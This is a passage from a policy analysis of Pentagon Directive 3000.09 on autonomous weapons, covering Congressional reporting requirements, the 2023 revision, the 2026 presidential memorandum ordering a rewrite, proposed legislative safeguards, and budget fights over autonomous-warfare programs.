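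A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy went slightly further in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop "We have started that process" and indicating that the details were classified. This may mean that at least one weapon had entered the review, or that staff had begun applying the new procedures without yet having a weapon to judge. In November a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

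The department answered in 2019, when the number was zero, so its later refusal to answer might suggest that the number has changed. But it might also refuse every time because it expects to review secret weapons someday, and a sudden "no comment" would then reveal them. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not. It said Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

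### What the Pentagon must now tell Congress

Congress has passed three laws that require disclosure. Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to describe and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service. The requirement covers changes to the policy's text, not decisions about particular weapons. Because the notice can arrive after a change has taken effect, lawmakers cannot use it to block one.

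U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, requires a yearly report to the defense committees, starting by December 31, 2025, and ending in 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review, and those that officials did not approve. The first report must cover "all relevant time periods", though the Secretary decides which ones are relevant.

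These lists would answer most of the questions that officials have refused to answer, but only for the committees. The law requires an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The section also doesn't define a lethal autonomous weapon system. The lists can leave out weapons that a service has judged exempt from the review, and those probably outnumber the weapons that must be listed.

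No report under section 1066 appears to have become public. The provision was already in the negotiated bill that DefenseScoop (2024) described in December 2024, so the Pentagon had a year to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in March 2026, almost three months after the first deadline, described the requirement but did not mention a submitted report. The committees may have received an unpublished one. But in June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive. The second report is due on December 31, 2026.

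In section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress required the Secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the waiver should last. Stating the duration is useful because the directive sets no time limit on waivers. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly lists, so the committees should also learn of any weapon that failed one.

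The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would add reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons and details of AI safety tests, according to NOTUS. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reported, so the committee was not trying to slow these weapons down.

| What happened to the weapon | What officials have made public | What the Pentagon must report to Congress |
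|---|---|---|
| It entered the senior review | None had by March 2019; some may have since | A yearly list of weapons under review |
| Senior officials approved it | No figure since 2019 | A yearly list, with dates |
| Senior officials did not approve it | No figure since 2019 | A yearly list |
| The Deputy Secretary waived the review | No figure | Notice within 30 days, and a yearly list with dates |
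| A service judged it exempt | No figure | Nothing |
| Its developers dropped or redesigned it to avoid the review | No figure | Nothing |

The last row matters most to anyone who thinks the directive held weapons back by discouraging people. Even complete reports to Congress would not show what that row describes.

### Officials who believed in a rule that did not exist

Allen corrected Marc Pelini, an Army colonel who headed the capabilities and requirements division of the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office. In a call with reporters in February 2021, Pelini discussed swarms of small drones that might one day require faster decisions than a single person can make. But he said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and attributed this to department policy.

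Pelini's mistake matters because his job dealt with what the military needed from its drone defenses, and the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against such swarms from senior review. Allen found it remarkable that, almost ten years after the department issued the policy, the officer responsible thought it forbade something it expressly allowed.

Pelini may have been thinking partly of another constraint, the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may fire. The Pentagon's account of the call, published by ASDNews as *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), attributes the limit to these rules. Commanders can make them stricter than the directive, and a crew would have to obey them even where the directive allowed more. Pelini himself, however, referred to "existing Department of Defense policy".

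Allen's other example is less convincing. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that he drew the line at lethal effects on another human, where a person had to take part in the decision. He thought this was "well within our current policies". Allen and the Breaking Defense report at the time both took him to be describing what policy required. But Murray could also have meant that he had set his own limit and that policy allowed it, which would have been true.

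Horowitz describes wider confusion about the directive. When his office began rewriting it, many people inside the Pentagon believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons. In 2025, some still thought it regulated research, experiments and prototypes, which it doesn't. He writes that senior leaders sometimes misstate the policy too, and that one Air Force official promised "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, which may add to the confusion.

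The mistake persisted after the 2023 revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the directive kept a human in the loop. This statement is weaker evidence than Pelini's of what weapon developers believe, because the official was reassuring the public during an argument about AI in the war in Iran, while Pelini was explaining what he thought his office could build.

### Whether a vague text deters more than a clear one

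Vagueness does not explain Pelini's mistake very well. The exemption for defending bases was one of the directive's more precise provisions, and anyone who checked it would have seen that it allowed a supervised gun to choose its own targets. Officials seem to have relied instead on the labels that reporters and other officers used. The undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may have contributed, since it sounds as if it requires a person at the moment of firing. A definition that gave the Phalanx gun's automatic mode as an example of appropriate judgment would have made that reading harder.

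A clear text can deter more than a vague one if it is stricter. A rule that a person must approve every shot would have left Pelini in no doubt, and it would have ruled out the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot. The department's policy was permissive, but some of its own people treated it as strict. For them, the vague text had the drawbacks of a prohibition, at least until somebody corrected them.

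Vagueness could also deter developers by leaving them unsure how much work approval would take. Engineers must retrain a machine-learning model with new data when the battlefield changes, and Allen wrote in his CSIS article that he could not tell from the 2012 text whether each retraining would send the weapon back through the whole review. If it did, he warned, the review could go from a formidable barrier to an insurmountable one. He proposed that the officials approve the retraining and testing methods once and specify which new features would need another review, much as the car industry handles software updates.

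The 2023 revision of the directive only partly settled when a modified system needs another review. Small updates should not need one, but developers still have to guess what counts as a substantial change. There is no public example of a program abandoned because of this uncertainty, before or after the revision.

Michael Klare and Paul Scharre think the 2023 text made approval easier to seek. If so, the old text had probably been deterring some proposals, and the number of proposals should have risen after January 2023. The August 2023 remark about having "started that process" is consistent with this. But by then the war in Ukraine had persuaded many officers that they needed drones that could work without a radio link, and the software had improved. Either change would have led to more proposals even under the old text.

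### Drone defenses, which rarely need the review

Counter-drone weapons are a useful test of whether the directive held autonomy back, because it exempts most of them from the senior review. The 2023 text extended the exemption for supervised defenses to networked ones supervised remotely. As Breaking Defense explained, such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site can stop it.

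The military has still been slow to buy these weapons. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued a memo meant to reform the department's historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The senior review can have caused little of that delay. If weapons that skip the review still take years to approve, abolishing it for other weapons might save less time than the White House expects.

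Whatever Pelini believed about the policy, there was also a good reason to be careful with automatic fire. Phalanx normally fires over open water, where a stray burst is unlikely to cause a catastrophe (Defense One, 2025). The same gun beside a town could kill residents. Even so, land-based drone defenses were becoming more autonomous by 2025, partly because shooting down drones with missiles was expensive. The directive had not changed since 2023, so the shift came from the threat, the cost and the equipment.

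Pelini's misunderstanding could still have delayed the military somewhat. To find out, a researcher would need to compare his office's requirements documents from 2021 with a later version written by someone who knew about the exemption. If the later version included an automatic mode that the earlier one had excluded on policy grounds, that would be strong evidence that the misunderstanding caused a delay.

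### Replicator as a test of the review

Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, should have shown whether the senior review hindered a large purchase. She wanted the military to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years, to speed up what she called a "too-slow shift" towards equipment that was "small, smart, cheap, and many". Hicks had signed the reissued directive seven months before the announcement, and as Deputy Secretary she could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

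Replicator is limited evidence of whether the directive held autonomy back. Hicks said the program was "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, DefenseScoop reported, so she could meet her target without buying any. Only drones that chose which targets to attack would need both rounds of approval, and one pair of approvals could cover thousands of identical drones, because the Department of Defense does not require a separate review for each copy of an approved weapon.

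No public evidence connects the senior review to a late or canceled Replicator purchase. The department does not discuss reviews, so a connection could exist without outsiders knowing. Planners could also have left out drones that choose their own targets because they did not expect to get two approvals in time. The review would then have affected what they bought without delaying any purchase.

People who doubted the plan in 2023 mostly pointed to problems other than the directive. Bajak reported that its funding was uncertain, its details were vague, and it would strain the Pentagon's purchasing system and workforce. Allen told him that the department was still struggling to adopt advances from the last breakthrough in machine learning. The department had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many of them still in testing. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a robotics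 center at George Mason University, said that no AI at the department was "running around on its own".

The software for the collaborative combat aircraft was a particular worry. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quoted Brett Darcey, a vice president of Shield AI, who called it "dangerous" to design the software before anyone had built the aircraft and thought a tested combination was years away. Shield AI sells drones, so Darcey had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of autonomy.

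In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent describes it as part of a strategy to deal with "technical and structural challenges" that had kept the military from adopting cheap drones in large numbers. The command's organizers want the services to create career fields for robotics and want Congress to grant powers to buy equipment. The administration had already ordered a new version of the directive in June, but evidently did not expect that alone to be enough.

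### Weapons that ended before the directive

The anti-ship Tomahawk, the radar-hunting Tacit Rainbow and the tank-hunting Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System programs had all ended before Ashton Carter signed the directive in 2012, so the directive cannot have stopped them.

The reasons are clearer for some of these weapons than for others. The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service, so American policy at the time can't have ruled out a missile that looked for its own ship. A practical explanation is more likely. A missile searching far from the ship that launched it may find nothing or find the wrong vessel, and planners who know where the enemy is don't need the search. For the tank hunters of the mid-2000s, the account of legal, ethical and technical doubts comes from Mark Gubrud, who campaigns against autonomous weapons. Budget officials might have given other reasons for the cancellations.

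These cases show that the United States could abandon autonomous weapons without the directive, but they don't rule out that the directive held autonomy back in later years. Sensors and software improved a great deal after 2012, so the old technical reasons for abandoning such weapons may have weakened while the review remained. The record before 2012 mainly shows that having few autonomous weapons was normal for the United States, so a low number afterwards needs no special explanation.

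### Harpy, V2U and Kargu-2

Other countries had no Directive 3000.09, so their weapons give some idea of what the United States might have built without it. The clearest case is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it autonomous. Just Security dates the Harpy's abilities to the early 1990s.

Harpy's targets are easier to recognize than tanks because it finds radars by their transmissions and does not have to tell a tank from a tractor in poor light. But Tacit Rainbow also targeted radars, and the United States dropped it. Since a workable Israeli weapon existed by the early 1990s, the limits of target recognition probably can't explain the American decision, but money, doctrine or a preference for weapons aimed by people might.

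Harpy is also the best evidence for the view that the directive deterred people after 2012. An American version would have needed the senior review because Harpy attacks radars without an operator choosing them. The technology was decades old and another country's military had used it for years, yet no service had put such a weapon through the review by March 2019. But the United States had shown just as little interest in such weapons in the twenty years before the directive.

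Russia's V2U is a much newer loitering munition. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, however, think it only comes close to full autonomy. The two accounts may differ on the facts, or on how much a drone must do by itself to count as autonomous.

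The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 is about how its users operated it in Libya. Just Security explains that Libyan government forces used the drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters. It attacked them without a data link to its operator, which led some analysts to conclude that it was fully autonomous, though its manufacturer denies this. The missing link doesn't prove autonomy, because an operator could have selected the target before the link ended, as with the Switchblade 600. The drone would have been autonomous if it had searched for a convoy on its own.

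These cases make it hard to judge how far the United States fell behind other countries. One weapon is clearly autonomous, but it attacks an unusually easy target. In the other cases, specialists disagree about what the machine did. The United States has not disclosed its own record either, so a count of autonomous weapons by country would rely on guesses about both the United States and the others.

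### How much the other causes explain

Unreliable target recognition explains more of the record than any other single cause. It accounts for which kinds of autonomous weapon militaries adopted. Harpy detects radar signals, and Phalanx detects fast objects approaching a ship. The tank hunters, which had to recognize a vehicle among many others on land, never entered service. Horowitz makes the same distinction for future weapons, finding it easier to imagine software that accurately attacks enemy ships or aircraft than software that decides whether a particular person is a combatant. Recognition does not explain, however, why the United States had no weapon like Harpy.

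The legal obstacle is largely a technical one. The lawyers at the 2003 meeting doubted autonomous weapons because they assumed that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, and better recognition would have answered much of their objection. The law of war requires that distinction with or without the directive, and every American weapon has to pass a legal review, so deleting the directive's own review requirement would make little difference to a weapon that could not be used lawfully. Legal caution could still have held back a weapon that would have passed review, if lawyers were as pessimistic about weapons that hunt radars as about those that hunt tanks.

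Commanders' distrust is harder to measure because officers rarely have to explain why they didn't ask for a weapon. Murray's line about lethal effects on people suggests that some commanders would have kept a person in the decision under any policy. The directive may have given these officers an official-sounding reason to do so. It may also have made others more comfortable with autonomous weapons, as Horowitz hopes, by promising that senior officials would check the weapons first. No survey or set of documents shows which effect was larger.

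The evidence on cost is thin and mixed. An autonomous drone costs more to develop than a guided one because it needs more testing and better sensors. But expensive defensive missiles and large drone crews are reasons to want more autonomy. Uncertain funding was a problem for Replicator, but it would have been one for remotely piloted drones too.

Jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomy, so it may explain when interest grew, though not why armies went without it. An army that expects its radio links to work can keep a person in charge of each strike and lose little. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt drones that depend on a pilot. Much of the American interest in weapons that choose their own targets therefore came after 2022, about when the department was clarifying the directive. A rise in proposals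 from 2023 onward would fit the new concern about jamming as well as it fits a clearer policy.

The directive may have held autonomy back, but only modestly. The senior review stopped no weapon before March 2019, unless officials refused one informally. Misreadings of the directive probably discouraged some work on defensive weapons that were exempt from review. The review may also have discouraged a few offensive weapons, and an American Harpy is the most likely example. The White House made the stronger claim that the policy seriously slowed the adoption of autonomous weapons. Supporting that claim would take at least one named weapon that worked and that a service wanted but did not field because of the review or fear of it. The memorandum names none, and neither Horowitz nor Allen, who both wanted to clear up the confusion, gives an example.

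## Whether the standard held when leaders wanted speed

President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, but he did not name a weapon that the directive had blocked. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had already survived one revision, which officials worked on in 2022 and issued in January 2023. As of December 2, 2026, three months after the deadline for the second revision, there was no public sign of it, so the phrase remains in the latest public version. Its presence there is a poor measure of how much restraint is left, because the department has meanwhile set out to change who buys autonomous weapons and has asked for far more money to build them and far less to test them.

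### What the 2023 revision changed

The officials who revised the directive kept its central phrase word for word and still did not define it. According to the department's account of the update, leaders thought the 2012 text was fundamentally sound, and one of the officials, speaking on background, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change." Most of the changes were clarifications, but a few altered what a program office may build without senior approval.

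| Subject | 2012 text | January 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | The same | None |
| Finding out whether a weapon needs review | No instructions | A flow chart and an advisory working group | Easier to apply |
| AI | No provisions of its own | The department's ethical principles for AI, and extra testing | Stricter |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area | Stricter |
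| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that defend bases and craft with people in them | Also those that defend deployed uncrewed craft, and networked defenses with a remote supervisor | Looser |
| Proof that a weapon works | Testing to "ensure" it | Testing to give "sufficient confidence" | Looser, or more candid |
| Semi-autonomous drones that lose contact | May attack only targets an operator has already selected | No explicit instruction | Looser on paper |
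| Military officer in the senior review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman | Slight |

The working group collects the information senior officials need but has no vote. Breaking Defense (2023) described the group as the form the senior review would take, but Michael Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive, told reporters that the approval requirements had not changed and that senior officials were still "making the call".

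The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was the most substantial loosening. The older exemption protects people who may die if a gun fires too late, a strong reason to skip two rounds of approval. An uncrewed supply vehicle is only equipment, and the person supervising its gun has to work from elsewhere over a radio link that an enemy can jam. Zachary Kallenborn's example of an armed robot dog shows the risk of exempting weapons in the situation where a human supervisor is least able to step in.

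The 2023 revision kept the phrase, but this was a weak test of whether the standard could hold when leaders wanted speed. Kathleen Hicks, who approved the revision, announced the Replicator drone program seven months later. She did not have to choose between the phrase and the program, because the phrase would not have stopped a service from buying thousands of drones. A requirement that obstructed a favored program would have come under much more pressure.

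### The order of June 5, 2026

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year. That would be a considerable change, since the department had left the 2012 text in place for a decade, apart from corrections to titles in 2017. Yearly review would give officials regular chances to fix outdated passages, but also to remove ones that new leaders find inconvenient.

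The White House wants the updated directive to account for rapidly evolving AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The directive must also follow the policy set out earlier in the memorandum, which requires agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and adapt commercial and open-source AI. The same policy requires them to assure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", test them rigorously, and hold commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum does not rank these goals, so whoever drafts the directive has to decide which tests are needed for assurance and which are unnecessary barriers.

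The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its closest wording is a complaint that America's competitors use autonomous technologies with little regard for "appropriate human oversight". This left the Pentagon's drafters free to keep, define or drop the directive's phrase.

The memorandum does define "controllability", as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon can be controllable without human judgment, and the reverse is also possible. A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off is controllable, even if nobody thought about any of the targets beforehand. With a homing missile that no one can recall after launch, a pilot chooses the target carefully but cannot correct anything afterward. American diplomats spent years in Geneva arguing for "judgment" over "control", partly because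 judgment covers weapons like that missile. If the drafters had replaced the old phrase with the memorandum's vocabulary, they would have moved closer to the wording that the United States had opposed, and might have created trouble for weapons that the military has used for decades.

#### Whether the update came out

There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. It may be late. The previous revision, published in 2023, was already under way when Gregory Allen wrote about it for CSIS in 2022, and 90 days was a short time for several under secretaries to agree on a text. The department may instead have finished a new version and withheld it. That would be a departure, since it published the 2012 and 2023 versions, but the memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, which could contain some of the new policy. The law requires the department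 to notify the defense committees of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

Until a new version appears, the public text still has the undefined phrase, both senior reviews and the Deputy Secretary's power to waive them. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline because careful officials refused to rush, or because the leadership found that it could get the speed it wanted without new wording.

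### Objections to a fast rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) argued, mainly on military grounds, that a hastily fielded weapon might kill American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts American forces. The host country might then restrict American access to its bases and airspace. An adversary who understood this could try to cause such an accident, for example by feeding false signals to a system that the Pentagon had not tested thoroughly against deception.

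Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that follows from an AI system's targeting recommendations;
- whether the department had assessed adversaries' interest in using such incidents to undermine American access to allied territory;
- how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation by adversaries;
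- what safeguards protected civilians in host nations;
- whether and how often it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it;
- who was responsible for reducing civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new organization for autonomous systems, had its own staff for this.

Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week. In the interview, Gallego made a moral argument that is not in the letter. He said that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

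One of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns killed two British airmen, which supports the first step in Gallego's argument. The shootdowns do not support the next step, because Britain kept fighting beside the United States. An ally that has already joined a war may forgive an accident that a neutral host or an ally at peace would not. The letter also goes beyond the directive, which probably does not cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters. The Pentagon could therefore improve the directive's existing text and still leave part of Gallego's first question unanswered.

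Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Even without a directive, the services have reasons to want weapons that work. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a munition, reveals the unit that launched it and may kill the people it was supposed to support.

An officer can want a reliable weapon without knowing whether he has one. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army believed it could trust Patriot's automatic mode, and John Hawley could not persuade it otherwise. Such confidence gives way only when someone runs realistic tests and has the standing to report bad results, so Horowitz's reply depends heavily on the testers. His reply also concerns reliability rather than judgment. Horowitz seems to recognize this, because in the same interview he suggested that Congress pass legislation to enshrine "the centrality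 of the human" in decisions about force.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that AI changes so quickly that a new policy may be outdated within six months. This problem affects any rewrite, fast or slow, and is a good argument for the yearly review. It also favors general wording over detailed rules, which is how the United States originally defended the word "appropriate."

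#### An officer's mistake as an argument for officers

One objection came from Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos's snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight.

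Ramos nevertheless argues against leaving such decisions to machines. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. On a wartime street, though, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from context and behavior. Ramos would welcome software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, as long as a person still decided. He thinks such software might have changed the outcome in 2009.

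Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, which no software could have done. His story is better evidence about responsibility than about judgment. It does not show that people judge better than machines, since every source he trusted was wrong in the same direction and his judgment did not rescue him. It also suggests a way to define "appropriate" more clearly without setting a single fixed level. Horowitz's view that autonomy works better on a "cleaner" battlefield supports a similar approach. A revised directive could, for example, require more human involvement for ground combat among civilians than for air combat over the sea, a scale the public text does not contain.

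#### Disagreement over the order itself

Groups that want tighter control of military AI were divided over the memorandum. EPIC, a privacy organization, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed updated guidance for autonomous weapons and better testing facilities. The group noted that Vice President J.D. Vance had just spoken at the Air Force Academy about the need for AI safeguards on such weapons, and it urged Congress to strengthen the AI provisions in the annual defense bill.

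These positions are compatible. An update could make weapons safer, for instance by specifying how to test software that engineers retrain every few weeks, or by covering the headquarters tools that the 2023 text leaves out. But that depends on the drafters, so the objectors turned to Congress.

### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act on June 10, five days after Trump's order. According to the Arms Control Association, the provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The draft also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure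 ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's bill is meant to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force.

The draft repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then lists what the systems must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene in or end an operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
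- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The systems must also comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and department policy. A new repository would hold data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not do so.

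#### How much content the list adds

NOTUS is right that none of this describes human judgment. The list covers equipment and records, so an operator could have a stop button, full sensor readings and a permanent log and still approve every target by reflex. There is no minimum time for a decision, such as the five seconds Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed, and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

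Even so, the list would have helped in the F-18 shootdown of 2003. Monitoring data might have reminded the tactical director that the batteries were in automatic mode. A record of how the computer chose its target would have shown investigators what went wrong. Such records resemble the encrypted log that Mark Gubrud proposed. Patriot's radar could have produced false tracks many times before one led to a pilot's death, and a database of near misses would be the obvious way to spot that pattern.

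Some weapons the military already relies on would not easily meet the requirement for a way to intervene. The Phalanx gun would, because its crew supervises it and can stop it. But the LRASM anti-ship missile can find and attack its target without contact with anyone. If the requirement applied to it, Lockheed Martin would have to add a data link that works near enemy ships, or argue that software that makes the missile break off is enough. Horowitz's air-to-air missile, designed for airspace where radio links fail, would have the same problem. The effect therefore depends largely on which systems the final law covers and what counts as intervention. A literal reading would be stricter than the directive has ever been, and the committee probably did not intend that, since it wants the Pentagon to use more of this technology.

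"Ultimate human responsibility" is the less demanding of the draft's two phrases. A commander can be responsible for a weapon's decisions without having made any of them, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while he is asleep. The phrase would secure the kind of accountability that Ramos accepted in 2009, but it would not require engineers to build anything differently.

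Writing the review process into law might have the greatest effect. The Deputy Secretary issued the directive and can reissue it without a senior review, but he could not remove a statutory review that way. The existing process includes the waiver for urgent military need, however, and if Congress copies the waiver too, the review would be permanent but still easy to skip.

#### What the House would add

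The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, which would bring in software like the Maven Smart System. Lawmakers were concerned about the use of AI to generate target lists and operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the revision would be a "big change".

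The House proposal does more to address the problem that worried witnesses at September's hearing on AI targeting, while the Senate draft does more to define what a weapon needs. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that the proposals before Congress still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. If the final law combined the Senate's list with the House's scope, staff officers would have to record how software nominated each target, which would help investigators after a strike like the one on the Iranian school.

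#### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that Congress had not passed the act by September 3. Lawmakers were still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails". The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists floor amendments to the House bill but no compromise text. On November 30, the officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Senate draft would permit, wrote as though they were still waiting for legislation.

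The act therefore does not seem to have become law by the start of December. House and Senate negotiators can drop provisions when they reconcile the two versions, so neither the Senate's list nor the House's extension is certain to survive. For now, the only binding additions to the directive are the reporting requirements that Congress has passed.

### Money, testers and the new command

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders pushed for speed through steps that left the wording of Directive 3000.09 unchanged. In January Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In July he put uncrewed offensive and defensive systems under a single manager who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he issued an order on counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson for the task force in charge said that it "will not accept a slow-moving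 bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

#### From $225 million to $54.6 billion

Trimble reports in *Pentagon's Little-known DAWG Fetches $54.6B In Spending Plan* that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the administration then requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. That is about 240 times as much. With that budget, the group could buy too many drones for people to attend to each one, and it would have to spend the money quickly.

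The group has received far less than that. The request depended on $350 billion in extra money that the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the congressional spending bills relied on that money, and lists the group's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses. House appropriators gave the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. That is less than 2 percent of the request, but more than four times what the group started with.

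The Senate's appropriators were more generous to defense as a whole. Their bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, says that nearly $69 billion requested as one-time spending would move into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities needs steady funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. The bill also includes $1.5 billion for more LRASMs and a second type of cruise missile under existing contracts. So the LRASM, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous years ago, has a firmer place in the budget than the new group's drones.

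Congress has so far slowed the spending plan much more visibly than the senior review has slowed any weapon. But appropriators objected to how the plan would be funded, so their bills are not evidence of caution about autonomy. Both chambers want more drones. If the money comes through the regular budget next year, that objection will no longer slow the plan.

#### The office that checks the tests

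The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of the military's weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress without going through the services that want to buy them. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in the same request that contained the $54.6 billion. But the Senate draft would give the office the large new task of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

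The cut would leave the directive unchanged. The services would still have to run realistic tests, and senior officials would still have to confirm the results before fielding a weapon that needs review. But fewer independent people would be available to check whether the tests were hard enough. For weapons exempt from the senior review, the service's own testers could be almost the only ones checking. Whether there is "sufficient confidence" in a weapon depends on who is judging, and a program office with a delivery date is easier to satisfy than an outside tester.

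Horowitz's argument is also most open to challenge here. A military that puts reliability first would probably spend more on testing as it buys more autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon proposed to spend less. The administration may have thought that the services could do the testing themselves or that simulation would make it cheaper, and the memorandum does call for an AI test range and standard testing methods. But the range and methods would have to be in use before they could replace an experienced office.

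In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also required an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will develop policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The committee can write good policy, but it cannot replace testers who are independent of those officials.

#### A command that buys and fights

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities" to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the military. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Engineers and businesses would work directly with the troops who use the equipment, and funding decisions would move closer to frontline units. He presented this as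 a lesson from Ukraine, where the advantage goes to whoever adapts fastest.

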